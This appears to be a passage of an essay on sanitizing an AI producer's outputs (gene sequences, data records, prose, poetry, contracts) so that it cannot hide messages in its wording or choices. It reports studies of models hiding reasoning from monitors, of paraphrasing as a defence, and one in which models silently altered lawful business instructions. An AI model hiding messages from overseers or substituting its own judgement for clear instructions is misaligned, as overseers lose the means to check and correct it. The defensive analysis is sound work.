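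A better rule can avoid some of the damage without giving the choice back to the producer. *Heterologous Protein Expression Is Enhanced by Harmonizing the Codon Usage Frequencies* describes choosing codons that the host cell uses about as often as the original organism used the codons they replace. This aims to keep slow stretches of translation slow, and it increased the production of foreign proteins. If a program applies the rule and always breaks ties the same way, the producer can't choose between codons. But the rule requires a natural gene to copy, and a newly invented protein doesn't have one. The laboratory could instead generate eight versions of the gene and test them all. Even if it let the producer pick the version, the producer would have 3 bits of choice instead of 425.

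The amino acid sequence can carry far more information. A chain of 300 amino acids can carry up to 1,297 bits, which would take nearly two years to deliver at the 2 bits a day suggested in the provably safe AI proposal. The real figure is lower because most random chains would be useless. But if 50 positions would each work equally well with either of two amino acids, the producer can encode 50 bits that no codon table can remove. The laboratory can't safely merge those versions into one without first showing that they all behave the same in the cell.

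### Records that have to stay exact

Rounding and averaging are safe only if somebody knows which details matter. If 1,999 gloves tear at 7.00 newtons and one tears at 0.70, the mean is 6.997, which rounds to 7.00. The summary therefore omits the weak glove, which could expose a nurse to infection. A rule that deletes extreme values as probable errors would also remove that glove's result from the full table.

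Time series have a similar weakness. If a vaccine fridge spends fifty minutes at 5°C and ten at 17°C, its average for the hour is 7°C, which hides the ten minutes above the 8°C limit. Sorting the readings by temperature would keep the warm ones but lose their order, so nobody could tell from them whether the fridge warmed up before or after somebody opened the door.

Raw images hold far more surplus information than tables do. A photograph with 12 million pixels and three colour values per pixel has 36 million lowest-order bits. A producer could hide 4.5 megabytes in them without anyone noticing a change in the picture. A sanitizer could overwrite those bits, but a microscopist who combines hundreds of exposures to bring out a faint structure may need them.

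When people keep a record for later reanalysis, they can't list in advance which details they are willing to lose, so it is safer to keep the producer away from the record. The instrument can write directly to storage that the producer can't alter, and the hospital can circulate a rounded copy while keeping the original sealed. A researcher with a new question can run new code on the original and receive only a rounded answer.

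If the producer itself made the record, the hospital can repeat a random sample of the measurements. That can expose invented values, but it won't reveal a message hidden in digits that normally vary between measurements. The hospital should also avoid training another model on the raw record, because even plain sequences of numbers can pass a trait between models.

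## Prose, from factual reports to fiction

Programs cannot convert different versions of a paragraph into a single agreed wording, although they can convert different spellings of ethanol into one. The nearest substitute is a paraphrase, which is meant to keep the meaning and replace the wording. A person or model that the user trusts restates the producer's text, so the producer no longer chooses the synonyms, clause order or punctuation.

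Suppose the hospital's essay about glove suppliers has twenty places where either of two words would do, such as "buy" and "purchase". The producer can choose among about a million versions with the same meaning, so those words can carry 20 bits. A paraphraser that picks each word without regard to the producer's choice removes all 20 bits. If it keeps five of the producer's choices, up to 5 bits get through.

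Paraphrasing doesn't reduce essays with the same meaning to a single normal form. It usually produces a different text for each, so the hospital can't test the method by checking that the results match character for character. It has to measure how much hidden information survives. As with a second model that rewrites code, the user also has to trust the paraphraser more than the producer.

### How much hidden information survives

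Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read that reasoning to check what a model is doing. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, asked whether a model could hide some of its steps from those readers in its choice of words. They trained one of OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to do this on an artificial task, and then tested paraphrasing as a defence:

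1. A producer, often GPT-4, answered a question and hid a random string of bits in the answer.
2. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer.
3. A decoder that knew the hiding scheme tried to recover the bits from the paraphrase.
4. GPT-4 judged the quality of the answers before and after.

The paraphraser was meant to be weaker than the model that wrote the text, because a paraphraser that can read a hidden message can also preserve it. The prompts were 256 open-ended requests and 254 maths problems.

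Paraphrasing nearly always left fewer than 2 bits of hidden information per answer, or under 3 bits per kilobyte of text (about 170 words). At that rate, the hospital's two-page essay could carry about 18 bits, and a 100,000-word novel could carry 1,800 bits, enough for about 225 characters.

Those figures apply only to the schemes that Roger and Greenblatt tried. Ordinary prose has room for much more hidden information. When Llama 2, a small open model, answered the open-ended requests, its choice of words amounted to about 783 bits per answer, or some 600 bits per kilobyte. The hidden messages were far shorter, at 30 bits in two of the schemes. Better schemes might get more through, and Roger and Greenblatt acknowledge that an advanced model could find some that people wouldn't think of.

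An average can also hide a serious leak. If a message is n bits long and the decoder recovers it perfectly in a fraction f of cases, the estimate of the bits that survive is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂((2ⁿ − 1)/(1 − f))

This assumes that a message gets through whole or not at all. With a 30-bit message that survives one time in twenty, C is only 1.2 bits, but each time the message survives, all 30 bits get through, which is enough for a six-letter word. A hospital that fears the leak of one particular fact should ask how often a complete message survives, as well as how many bits survive on average.

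The defence added about 5% to the cost of a GPT-4 answer, at October 2023 prices, and about 50% to the waiting time. Scores on the open-ended requests fell by 8%, but the maths answers lost very little quality. When GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased GPT-4's maths answers, they kept almost all of their advantage over the answers it wrote alone, so the weaker model was passing on reasoning that it couldn't have produced itself. A prose sanitizer must be able to do this if users are to benefit from a producer more capable than the sanitizer.

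Roger and Greenblatt planted their messages, but a 2025 experiment looked for hidden content that a model might have developed by itself while learning to reason. The researchers took 10,000 pieces of mathematical reasoning by an early version of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which had led to correct answers. They had an older Claude model paraphrase them, then trained one copy of the underlying model on the paraphrases and another on the originals. If the exact wording had carried useful information, the copy trained on paraphrases should have done worse.

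The two copies scored almost the same on a standard set of maths problems. Smaller models that learned from blank reasoning, or from a list of the numbers from 1 to 3,000, did poorly, so the reasoning mattered. This is good evidence that the wording of that model's mathematical reasoning carried nothing important. However, the test covered only one early version of the model and one subject, and a paraphrase that stayed too close to the original could have kept some hidden content. Whether paraphrasing makes text safe as training data is a separate question.

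Later work finds that information can also be encoded in choices of meaning, which paraphrasing preserves. Roger and Greenblatt expected some trouble of this kind, because a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace an essay's example with another that works as well. They suggest penalizing the producer unless it uses the standard example, such as the first one in the relevant Wikipedia article. Similarly, the hospital could ask for the most recent late delivery instead of letting the producer choose one.

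### What a rewrite does to the facts

A paraphraser can also damage the content. If the producer writes that Norvane delivered 96% of its orders within five days, the paraphrase might say that nearly all orders arrived within a week. That reads well, but the hospital no longer gets either of the original figures.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) reports a large test of how well models preserve the documents they edit. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography, music notation and fiction. Every editing task comes with its reverse. For example, the model splits an organization's accounts into a file for each type of expense, then merges the files into one ledger in date order. It does the two tasks in separate sessions and isn't told that the second undoes the first,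 so a perfect model would return the original document. Ten of these round trips make a chain of 20 edits.

A program then scores the result against the original. It first converts both documents into a standard structure, so that harmless changes of format don't count as damage. A recipe, for example, becomes a list of ingredients with quantities, a list of steps and a list of tips. A model loses no points for writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g, but it loses many for writing 800 g. The structure serves as a normal form for the recipe's facts, although it ignores the cook's writing style.

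The researchers tested 19 models. The table shows the average share of a document that survived for the three best and for GPT-4o, an older model.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

After 20 edits, the three best models had corrupted an average of about 25% of a document, and the average for all 19 models was about half. A sanitizer normally paraphrases a text once, so the first column is the closer guide. DELEGATE-52 leaves out most stylistic rewriting because no instruction can exactly undo it, so even that column is an indirect guide. Paraphrasing a letter may be easier than sorting and splitting a ledger, but a paraphraser changes nearly every sentence, so it has more chances to make mistakes.

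The damage was uneven. About 80% of it came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6.5% of the chains had a loss that large in the first round trip, and 38% had one by the end. A hospital that paraphrased a hundred reports might therefore get mostly good copies and a few very bad ones, which a check of five or ten copies could easily miss.

Better models' failures are also harder to see. Weak models mainly deleted content, which makes a document visibly shorter. With the two Claude 4.6 models, deletion accounted for only about a quarter of the loss, and the rest came from content that was still there but wrong.

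Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved at least 98% of the document after 20 edits. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 fields. VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content* lists fiction, earnings statements and recipes among the fields where models struggled. Laban and colleagues looked for the cause in single round trips by GPT-5.2 and found that documents with more ordinary prose lost more content and repetitive documents lost less.

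Both effects were modest, and structured records such as ledgers were also difficult. They scored 91.5% on average, compared with 94.4% for creative and media files and 97.3% for science and engineering files.

Document length mattered more. GPT-5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) through 20 edits, but only 60% of documents ten times as long. This suggests paraphrasing a long report in short pieces. In the Claude experiment, though, paraphrases made piece by piece had a less consistent style, and the model that learned from them did slightly worse.

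Leaving out files that GPT-5.4 didn't have to edit also raised its score after 20 edits, from 71.5% to 77.8%. A paraphraser should therefore receive little besides the text it has to paraphrase.

### Checking the copy

The hospital might ask another model whether the paraphrase means the same as the original. Laban and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.4 and found that its ratings matched their own scores only moderately. Among pairs of documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in those scores. AI judges tended to overrate documents that looked like the original but contained consequential errors.

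Simple checks on particular facts are more reliable. A program can list every number, date and company name in both texts and stop the paraphrase if the lists differ. It would catch the missing 96%, but not a change from "rarely tears" to "never tears". Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, which followed the study, describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and points out that commercial systems can reduce such damage with checks and specialized tools. VentureBeat concludes that people should review such work step by step, since a model can perform well for several rounds and then fail badly. In the article, Laban advises building applications around short, transparent tasks.

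All the models in the study are now out of date. Laban and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that scored 14.7% after 20 edits and a version of GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, that scored 71.5%. Laban expects models to reach the top of the scale soon if this rate of improvement continues. The figures therefore describe models as of early 2026, and accidental damage is probably less common in the newest ones.

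More capable models can still depart from a text on purpose. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that two parties had already negotiated. The test counted how often a model silently weakened or changed what it had been told to write. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with 5.8% for the other 13 models together. When AlShikh challenged Claude about 65 of these changes, it admitted in about three quarters of cases that it had substituted its own judgement.

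The models in this test were drafting documents, and a model may interfere less when it paraphrases a finished text. The result still matters for choosing a sanitizer, because a paraphraser that softens a harsh but accurate sentence about Norvane's gloves gives the hospital its own slant in place of the producer's. The two most capable models from one company did worst in the test, so capability alone is a poor reason to trust a paraphraser.

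### Whether any rewrite keeps the meaning

Better models might eliminate factual errors, but Alpert (2026) argues in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* that "every rewrite and rephrase changes the meaning of your writing". The essay is a policy on AI writing for engineers at the company Clay. Alpert reasons that wording and structure determine which ideas readers take to be important. The author knows those ideas in detail, but a rewriter has only the text and so, on this view, loses information when changing the wording.

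Taken literally, this claim is too strong for the hospital's purposes. "Norvane can deliver by May" and "Norvane is able to deliver by May" may differ slightly in tone, but a buyer would make the same decision after reading either one. For many purposes, a rewrite can keep everything that matters.

As a warning about paraphrasers, though, Alpert's argument is sound. Consider four versions of one finding:

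- The gloves may tear when wet.
- The gloves can tear when wet.
- The gloves sometimes tear when wet.
- Wet gloves are liable to tear.

A paraphraser could easily treat these as the same. The first might mean that nobody has tested wet gloves, while the third implies that somebody has seen them tear. The hospital would want a test in the first case and a different glove in the third. The paraphraser usually doesn't know how the writer reached the sentence, so it can't tell which differences matter. The hospital would be safer asking how many wet gloves the producer tested and how many tore.

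Alpert wants to protect human authors from AI rewriting, which harms their work if it loses their emphasis. A sanitizer protects readers from an AI author, and removing that author's emphasis may be its purpose. If the producer structured its essay to make Norvane look good, the hospital is better off without that structure. But a faithful paraphraser will try to keep the emphasis, because it is part of the meaning, and an unfaithful one will lose the caveats along with the emphasis.

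Alpert suggests that people who have used AI to expand a short prompt into a long document share the prompt instead. This works well as a sanitizer because the prompt contains everything the person wanted to convey, and the AI had no part in writing it. For example, when a ward manager types "glove delivery moved to Thursday, use back entrance" and asks for a polite email to all staff, the hospital can sanitize the email perfectly by sending the original line instead.

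### Reports and essays

How much value prose loses when it is sanitized depends mainly on how fully the user can say beforehand what they need from it. A hospital's weekly delivery report loses little. If staff only want to know what arrived, when, and how many boxes were damaged, the hospital can replace the prose with a table instead of paraphrasing it. The AI then no longer chooses the words, though it can still misreport a number or leave out a delivery.

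An incident report is harder to sanitize. If a box of gloves failed during an operation, the times and batch numbers fit in a table, but the explanation doesn't. A form can limit the producer to a few sentences under each of three headings: what happened, what staff did and the likely cause. A trusted person then restates those sentences. This keeps the sequence of events and removes most of the freedom to dramatize, but it may lose a detail that no heading covers, such as a nurse's remark that the box smelled odd.

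Some reports are written partly to make the author think a problem through. Alpert gives the example of reviews that engineers write after a system fails. If the hospital has nurses write incident reports for that reason, a report by an AI system wouldn't serve that purpose, however thoroughly it was sanitized.

An essay that argues for a conclusion can still be useful without its original wording. Suppose the producer argues that the hospital should buy all its gloves from one firm. A sanitizer could turn the essay into a list of claims for and against, in a fixed order of cost, safety and supply, with one sentence and one source for each. A committee could check the list more easily than the essay, but it would no longer see how the claims depend on each other. Using one supplier is both cheaper and riskier, and the list would leave out the explanation of why the saving is worth the risk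 in this case, which may be the useful part of the essay.

Paraphrasing the whole essay would keep that paragraph, along with the order and emphasis the producer used to persuade. So the hospital has to choose between a list that drops some of the reasoning and a paraphrase that keeps some of the slant. The list is usually better for a purchase that people can check in other ways. But a list would be worthless for a personal essay, because readers want to follow how the writer thinks through a subject.

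### What rewriting does to a story

Suppose the hospital asks the producer for a story to read to children before they have their tonsils out. In the story, a rabbit goes into hospital, falls asleep, wakes with a sore throat and eats ice cream. One sentence is "The lift hummed like a fridge with a secret." A paraphraser might change it to "The lift made a low noise."

If the story only has to tell children what will happen to them, the two sentences are equivalent, and the hospital could even use a list of events. But if it also has to hold a frightened six-year-old's attention, the paraphrase has removed the wording that did that. Roger and Greenblatt similarly expected paraphrasing to do little harm in programming, medicine or law, but to reduce the quality of poetry and other tasks where exact wording matters.

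Rewriting doesn't always make creative prose worse, especially when an AI wrote it. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) took paragraphs of published fiction and creative non-fiction, worked out an instruction that could have produced each one, and gave the instructions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Eighteen professional writers then edited 1,057 of the models' paragraphs, making 8,035 changes, or nearly eight per paragraph. The researchers sorted the changes by seven kinds of fault, such as clichés and unnecessary explanation. None of the three models wrote better than the others.

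The researchers also had models find and rewrite the faults, guided by examples of the writers' edits. Expert judges generally preferred the paragraphs edited by the professional writers, then those edited by models, then the unedited ones. So a second model improved the prose on average. All three models are now old, and current ones may need different corrections.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to replace an AI system's wording, but the editors weren't sanitizing, because eight changes leave much of a paragraph as the producer wrote it. Some of the best changes also added meaning. In one of the study's examples, a daughter and father visit a restaurant "where the hum of conversation mingles with the clinking of chopsticks". The edited version cuts that phrase and explains that the two have eaten there together for two years, since the mother died. The paragraph is better because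 of a fact that the producer never supplied. A sanitizer that worked this way would be a co-author, and the hospital would have to trust what it invented as well as its accuracy.

### Voice and variety

A paraphraser also makes different texts more alike in style. Chakrabarty and colleagues summarize earlier research on people who write with AI help. Two studies, one by Padmakumar and He and one by Anderson and colleagues, found that this help made the content of different people's work more alike. Other studies found less variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and style. One found that AI suggestions could change the emotional tone of a person's writing, and another that stories by language models were uniformly positive and lacked tension.

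Most of these studies concern drafting with AI, not paraphrasing a finished text, but an AI paraphraser has the same stylistic tendencies. If it restates stories by a hundred authors, readers will probably find it harder to tell the authors apart.

This uniformity is useful for a sanitizer because the more predictable the output's wording is, the less it can reveal about the input's wording. A perfectly uniform style would be close to a normal form. A hospital loses nothing when all its delivery notes sound alike, and staff may find them easier to read, but a magazine that ran every story through the same paraphraser would lose much of what its readers pay for.

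The hospital could ask the paraphraser to imitate the original voice. That would restore some variety, but a voice consists largely of repeated small choices, such as short sentences or favorite words, and preserving those choices would leave them under the producer's control. The hospital could instead choose a voice itself, such as that of a grandmother who dislikes adjectives, which would give the story character that the producer didn't choose.

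### The heresy of paraphrase

Poetry is the hardest kind of writing to sanitize. In "The Heresy of Paraphrase", a chapter of *The Well Wrought Urn* (1947), the American critic Cleanth Brooks argued that a poem's meaning can't be separated from its form. He thought a prose summary could only roughly indicate what a poem says, and that readers were wrong to treat the summary as the poem's real meaning. According to Brooks, a poem holds conflicting attitudes together through its images, rhythm and tone, and a prose summary keeps at most one of those attitudes.

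A line from one of Shakespeare's sonnets about ageing shows what Brooks had in mind. The speaker compares himself to a tree in late autumn and calls its branches "Bare ruined choirs, where late the sweet birds sang". A paraphrase such as "leafless branches where birds sang until recently" might be accurate, but it would lose the comparison to a church. Choirs are the part of a church where singers sit, and England was full of ruined monasteries when Shakespeare wrote. The critic William Empson observed in 1930 that the comparison works for many reasons, including that choirs are made of wood and that people sing there in rows. A paraphraser could spell out all these connections, but the result would be a paragraph of commentary instead of a line of verse.

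Brooks allowed that paraphrases are useful as shorthand, provided that nobody confuses them with the poem. The disagreement is over how much a paraphrase can keep. Plot, character and much of the thought evidently survive a complete change of wording, so the heresy of paraphrase is less serious than its name suggests. A translator replaces every word, yet people who know no Russian read Tolstoy with great pleasure and can discuss the characters with people who read the original. Children have read short versions of Robinson Crusoe for generations, and Charles and Mary Lamb's prose retellings of Shakespeare's plays, published in 1807, are still in print.

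These examples support sanitizing for novels more than for poems. Much of a novel's value is in its events and characters, which a translator can preserve, while a short lyric has little apart from its wording. A successful translation of a poem may owe its success to the translator. Edward FitzGerald's English version of the *Rubáiyát of Omar Khayyám* (1859) became one of the best-known poems in the language, but it follows the Persian very loosely, and the wording and many of the ideas are FitzGerald's.

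Similarly, if the hospital wanted a poem for its memorial garden, it could have a human poet write new lines from the producer's theme and images, much as another writer might write a story from an outline. The poem could be excellent, but it would show only that the producer can supply a theme and images, and the hospital would have paid a poet to write it.

### What can still be cleaned in a poem

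If the hospital wants the producer's own poem, it has to accept the words in their order. It can still control everything around them.

Sanitizing starts with the characters. Unicode, the standard that computers use to store text, includes more than 150,000 of them. Some are invisible, and others look the same as ordinary letters but have different codes. An English poem needs only capital and small letters, some punctuation marks, the space, the line break and perhaps the digits. A sanitizer can keep a list of these and reject or replace everything else. The list has to suit the language, since French needs accents and Vietnamese needs many more. Somebody can also retype the poem from a printed page, which removes invisible characters because they don't show on paper.

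A program can then remove spaces at the ends of lines, use one kind of quotation mark throughout and leave a single blank line between stanzas. The finished text should go into a new file, because otherwise the original file's metadata may go with it, including the author's name, editing times, comments and earlier drafts. The hospital can choose the typeface and page size itself. None of this requires judgement about poetry, and most poems lose nothing by it.

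Some poems do lose something when their line breaks or punctuation are changed. The lines of George Herbert's "Easter Wings" shorten and lengthen so that each stanza is shaped like a pair of wings, and a program that merged the lines into a paragraph would destroy that shape. Emily Dickinson used dashes where other poets would have used commas or full stops. Her first editors followed a sensible rule when they replaced many of the dashes with conventional marks in 1890, but they removed part of what later readers came to value. An edition that restored the dashes did not appear until 1955.

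The hospital can avoid this by deciding the form before the producer writes. It could ask for fourteen lines of ten syllables, with a fixed rhyme scheme, ordinary punctuation and no unusual spacing. A program can check most of that, and the producer then has no layout to choose. But the producer still chooses the words. A sonnet has about 600 characters, and at the rate Roger and Greenblatt measured for a chatbot's ordinary answers, its wording would carry about 370 bits. A rhyme scheme and a metre reduce that number, but good poets use less predictable words than chatbots do, which raises it.

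## Legal documents

Courts use the exact wording of a contract to decide what people owe each other, so rewriting the contract can change who has to pay. Other legal work, sometimes in the same file, only reports information, and a hospital can sanitize it about as easily as a delivery report.

### Legal text that reports

Suppose Norvane's gloves keep tearing, and the hospital's lawyers ask the producer for a chronology of the dispute. The lawyers can reduce the chronology to a table in which each row has a date, an event type from a fixed list (order, delivery, complaint or reply) and the number of the document that proves it. A clerk can check each date against the document. A completed form is already close to such a table.

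The lawyers also want a research memo on whether the hospital can cancel the contract. The memo can become a list of legal propositions, each with a case, a court, a year and a quotation from the judgment. A program can look up each case in a database and compare the quotation with the judgment character by character. This catches invented cases and altered quotations, but not a real case that doesn't support the proposition it is cited for, so a lawyer still has to read the cited passages.

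The database also can't show which cases the producer left out. If twelve cases are relevant and the memo cites five, the producer can choose from 792 possible selections, which gives it 9.6 bits of choice, and it could omit every case that favours Norvane. The lawyers can remove that choice by running a search themselves and requiring an entry for each result, marked as helpful, harmful or irrelevant. Case summaries are easy to sanitize in the same way, because the lawyers can go back to the full judgment.

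A report can acquire legal effect when somebody relies on it. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) describes how Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about the airline's rules on bereavement fares. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the chatbot was only supposed to summarize a policy. A hospital should therefore treat text as having legal effect if outsiders may act on it, whatever the document is called.

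### Legal text that acts

The legal effect of contracts, statutes, wills and pleadings (the documents that set out each side's case in a lawsuit) depends on their wording. A will gives a house to whoever its words describe, and a party that leaves a claim out of its pleading may lose the claim. People who signed a contract or a will have not signed a later paraphrase of it.

Even a comma can affect how a law is read. In *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), the US Court of Appeals for the First Circuit had to decide whether a Maine dairy owed its delivery drivers overtime pay. Maine law exempted from overtime the "canning, processing, preserving, freezing, drying, marketing, storing, packing for shipment or distribution of" perishable foods. The drivers distributed food but said they didn't pack it. They read the last words as one activity, packing, whether for shipment or for distribution.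 The dairy read them as two activities, distribution and packing for shipment.

Both sides had good grammatical arguments. The dairy pointed out that the only "or" in the list comes before "distribution", where a writer would normally mark the last item. The drivers replied that every other exempt activity ends in "-ing", so the legislature would have written "distributing". On appeal, the judges found the text ambiguous and ruled for the drivers under a Maine rule that favours workers when wage laws are unclear.

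A comma after "shipment" would have decided the case in the dairy's favor. But Maine's drafting manual told drafters to leave out the comma before the last item in a list, though it also warned them to be careful when an item has a modifier. A sanitizer that applied the main rule to every list would delete this kind of comma, which is harmless in most prose but could change the meaning of a legal document.

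Rewording had probably caused the problem. The dairy argued that the legislature had modelled the exemption on a 1961 provision, which covered work "in" packing products for shipment and "in" distributing them. The exemption dropped the second "in" and changed "distributing" to "distribution". The First Circuit observed that these changes made a clear text unclear. Later in 2017, Maine's *An Act To Update the Statutes Governing the Bureau of Labor Standards* put semicolons between the activities and restored "distributing". The new wording applied retroactively to 1995, except in cases pending on 12 March 2017, the day before the drivers won.

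The U.S. Supreme Court's *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024) concerned the word "and". Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced a minimum of 15 years in prison. A judge may ignore such a minimum if the defendant meets five criteria. One of these requires that the defendant "does not have" the following, which depend on points that sentencing guidelines assign to earlier convictions:

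- (A) more than 4 points, leaving out 1-point offences
- (B) a prior 3-point offence, and
- (C) a prior 2-point violent offence

Pulsifer had two 3-point offences, so he had A and B but not C. He argued that only the combination of all three would disqualify him, while the government argued that any one of them was enough. Seven federal appeals courts had already considered the question and split four to three.

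The Supreme Court held that both readings were grammatical and decided for the government, 6–3, based on context. Anyone with both a 3-point and a 2-point offence already has at least five points, so condition A would have no effect on Pulsifer's reading. His reading would also have helped someone with several violent 3-point offences while excluding someone with a lighter record.

A paraphraser would probably have changed the list to "has none of these" or "does not have all of these". Either wording would have decided who could escape a mandatory minimum, though it sounds like a harmless clarification. Even the Court misstated the rule in one sentence of the opinion as first issued, which describes an eligible defendant as someone who doesn't have "four criminal-history points". The statute excludes only people with more than four.

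These cases don't show how often rewording changes anyone's rights, because people rarely go to court over a sentence whose meaning they agree on. Careful rewording probably wouldn't change anyone's rights under most clauses in most contracts, but nobody can reliably pick out the exceptions beforehand. Some clauses are also vague on purpose, because neither side would have signed a clearer one.

### The evidence for plain English

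The best evidence that legal wording can change safely comes from experiments by Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson. Their 2022 paper, *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, analysed about 10 million words of text. Contracts had unusually high proportions of rare jargon, passive verbs and clauses inserted in the middle of other clauses. The researchers then rewrote passages without these features and tested what readers remembered.

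According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese*, nonlawyers recalled about 38% of the passages written in legalese and 45% to 50% of the plain ones. In a second study in 2023, lawyers did the same tasks and recalled about 45% of the legalese and just over 50% of the plain versions. Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don’t Understand Legalese, New Study Shows* reports that the sample was 105 US attorneys. Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated the plain versions as better written, more likely to win a client's agreement, and equally enforceable.

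This is good evidence that traditional style makes contracts harder to understand, but much weaker evidence that a plain version would have the same effect in court. Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, argues in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese* that the question about enforceability was empty, because if the two versions mean the same and the original is enforceable, the plain one must be too. He also suspects that the passages left out phrases that lawyers fight over, such as "consequential damages" and "time of the essence". Replacing those phrases might have changed the meaning, and a sanitizer's user needs to know about such changes.

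Two versions of a contract can also both be enforceable without meaning the same thing. For example, one might give Norvane 30 days to replace torn gloves and the other 60. Each lawyer in the study saw only one version of a given passage, so the ratings couldn't reveal such a difference. A better test would give two groups of lawyers different versions of a clause and the same set of disputes, then compare who they thought would win each one.

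These objections don't apply to a new contract written in plain English, because the parties can read it, argue about it and sign it. A sanitizer that simplifies a contract after they have agreed on it changes the wording without giving them that chance.

### How faithfully models redraft legal text

Beauchemin and colleagues ran a test closer to what a sanitizer does. They took 297 passages from Quebec insurance forms, had GPT-4 Turbo simplify them, and asked five law students to score how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. Simplifying can change that meaning because ordinary synonyms may not be legal synonyms. In Quebec's road law, a bicycle is a "vehicle" but not an "automobile", so swapping those words could change what a policy covers.

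The students barely agreed with each other. Their scores matched 26% of the time, and their agreement was 0.10 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Exact matches are rare on a ten-point scale, and lawyers who saw the full contract instead of isolated passages might agree more. Still, a hospital can't have much confidence in a rewriting if trained readers can't agree on whether it worked.

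Software did little better. Several standard programs for comparing meaning gave higher scores than the students did in about 80% of cases. Beauchemin and colleagues trained their own program, which tracked the students' average score well, but the students had disagreed with one another. The researchers concluded that the only complete test of legal meaning would be to argue the matter before a tribunal.

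Making a legal text easier to read can also make it less accurate. *From Benchmarking to Reasoning* (Le, 2026) tested four models from around 2024 on simplifying Vietnamese law. Grok-1 wrote the most readable and consistent versions but lost legal detail. Claude 3 Opus scored well for accuracy, but a closer analysis of 60 articles of law found many subtle reasoning errors.

Some of the most harmful changes are tiny. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark of deliberately altered contracts, gives the example of changing "Employees shall receive overtime pay" to say they "may receive" it if management decides, which contradicts US federal law. But the benchmark's instructions don't count a change from "will comply" with employment law to "shall make reasonable efforts to comply" as a clear contradiction. The weaker promise is lawful, so a checker that looks only for unlawful clauses would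 miss it, and the hospital would lose something it had bargained for.

Models also leave out necessary exceptions when they write clauses from scratch. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) had four small, cheap models draft almost 9,000 contract clauses and rated each by its worst defect. Only 23.9% were ready to use. Another 36.3% were ambiguous or risky, and 22.9% were seriously flawed or possibly unenforceable. In one typical failure, a clause limited a supplier's liability to the fees paid but omitted the usual exceptions for fraud and breach of confidentiality.

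Three models rated the clauses, including one of the four that had drafted them, and people reviewed only about a tenth of the results, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Larger models may also do better. But the clauses looked professional despite their missing exceptions, and a faithful paraphrase would have omitted the same exceptions.

### Choosing from approved clauses

Limiting the producer's choices before it drafts anything is safer. The hospital's lawyers can write a library of clauses for the producer to pick from, much as an oracle picks from a list of safe answers. The producer returns only a code number for each clause it picks, and a program assembles the contract.

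Lawyers already work somewhat like this when they copy old contracts, which Martínez and colleagues suspect they do partly because those contracts have proved enforceable. A clause library keeps that advantage, and the people who write it can include the usual exceptions in every version of a liability clause. But it won't contain clauses for an unusual deal, and a producer allowed to add its own for such cases could write prose freely again.

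If the contract has ten headings, such as delivery, payment and liability, and each has three approved versions, the producer can assemble 59,049 contracts, which gives it 15.8 bits of choice. The lawyers can read all 30 clauses but not every combination, and clauses that are acceptable on their own may conflict. For example, one might provide compensation of up to 20% of an order's price while another limits all liability to 5%. The lawyers can list which versions may appear together, or approve four complete contracts, which leaves the producer 2 bits of choice.

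### One clause in a template

A template fixes the words and leaves typed fields, each of which accepts only certain values. For late deliveries, the hospital might use this clause:

> If the Supplier delivers an order more than [grace] working days late, the Supplier shall pay the Hospital [rate] of the order's price for each further working day, up to [cap] of that price.

| Field | Permitted values | Choice |
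|---|---|---|
| Grace | 0 to 7 days | 3 bits |
| Rate | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% | 2 bits |
| Cap | 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% | 2 bits |

The producer can fill the template's fields in 128 ways, so it has 7 bits of choice. If it wrote a clause of the same length freely, it would have roughly 110 bits, at the rate measured for a chatbot's ordinary answers. The template removes choices that somebody might later argue about, such as the choice between "working days" and "business days". The lawyers have to define "working day" for the template, but only once.

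No normal form can reduce the 7 bits further, because any two combinations require different payments for some length of delay. Suppose an order worth $20,000 arrives twelve working days late. On the mildest terms, Norvane owes 0.5% for each of five days, or $500. On the harshest terms, twelve days at 2% would come to 24%, so the cap applies and Norvane owes $4,000.

The hospital can set the grace period and the cap itself, which leaves only the 2 bits in the rate. It could set the rate too, but then it would not benefit from what the producer knows about fair terms in the glove trade. The lawyers should also check the extreme combinations, because some courts refuse to enforce a payment that is out of proportion to the harm.

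### Rules written as code

The payment in that clause can also be written as a formula. If an order is d working days late, the share of the price that Norvane owes is

min(cap, rate × max(0, d − grace))

Catala, a programming language for turning statutes into code, extends this idea to whole laws. Lawyers and programmers work through a statute together and put the code for each passage next to its text. The language handles general rules with exceptions, the structure most statutes use. Its designers used it to program the rules for French family benefits and found a mistake in the government's software.

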